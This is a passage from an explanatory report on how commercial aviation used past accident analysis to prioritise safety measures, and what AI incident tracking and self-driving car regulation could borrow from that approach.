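Commercial aviation is the clearest example of safety spending guided by the mix of past accident types. In 1997 a US government commission called for the fatal accident rate to be cut by a factor of five within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to decide what to do first.

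Its analysts sorted past accidents into categories such as loss of control, runway collisions and "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. They studied what went wrong in each category, estimated how far each proposed safety measure would have reduced the risk, and weighed the expected benefits against the costs. This is essentially the same calculation as for safeguards A and B, with detailed investigations to support the figures.

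One measure to keep aircraft from flying into terrain was a device that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the crew of high ground ahead. The FAA required airliners to carry such devices by 2005. According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

The team can't take credit for all of this. Investigators called for better terrain warnings after an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, and airlines had begun to install them before the team made its choices. Aircraft and training were improving anyway. Fatal crashes were also so rare that the result depends on the years chosen. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. Even so, the team left a record of specific decisions and the accident analysis that preceded them. Nobody has published such a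 record for AI incident counts.

Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to reproduce for AI. Airliners stay in service for decades, so the accidents of the 1990s were still a good guide to the risks of 2005, whereas AIID's mix of incidents for 2023 was badly out of date by 2025. The aviation team also included most of the organisations that had to carry out its decisions, but a similar team for AI could not include the anonymous users of deepfake software. Pilots can often report their own mistakes without punishment. McGregor considers this practice essential to aviation's success, and AI companies lack it.

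The AI field could borrow more from aviation. One of the problems listed in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) is that nobody has systematically applied the lessons of other sectors. Self-driving cars would be the easiest place to begin, because there are only a few operators, they need permits, and California already collects their collision reports and mileage. A regulator could sort the collisions by cause, estimate how many each proposed measure would have prevented, and publish the ranking before deciding which measures to require.
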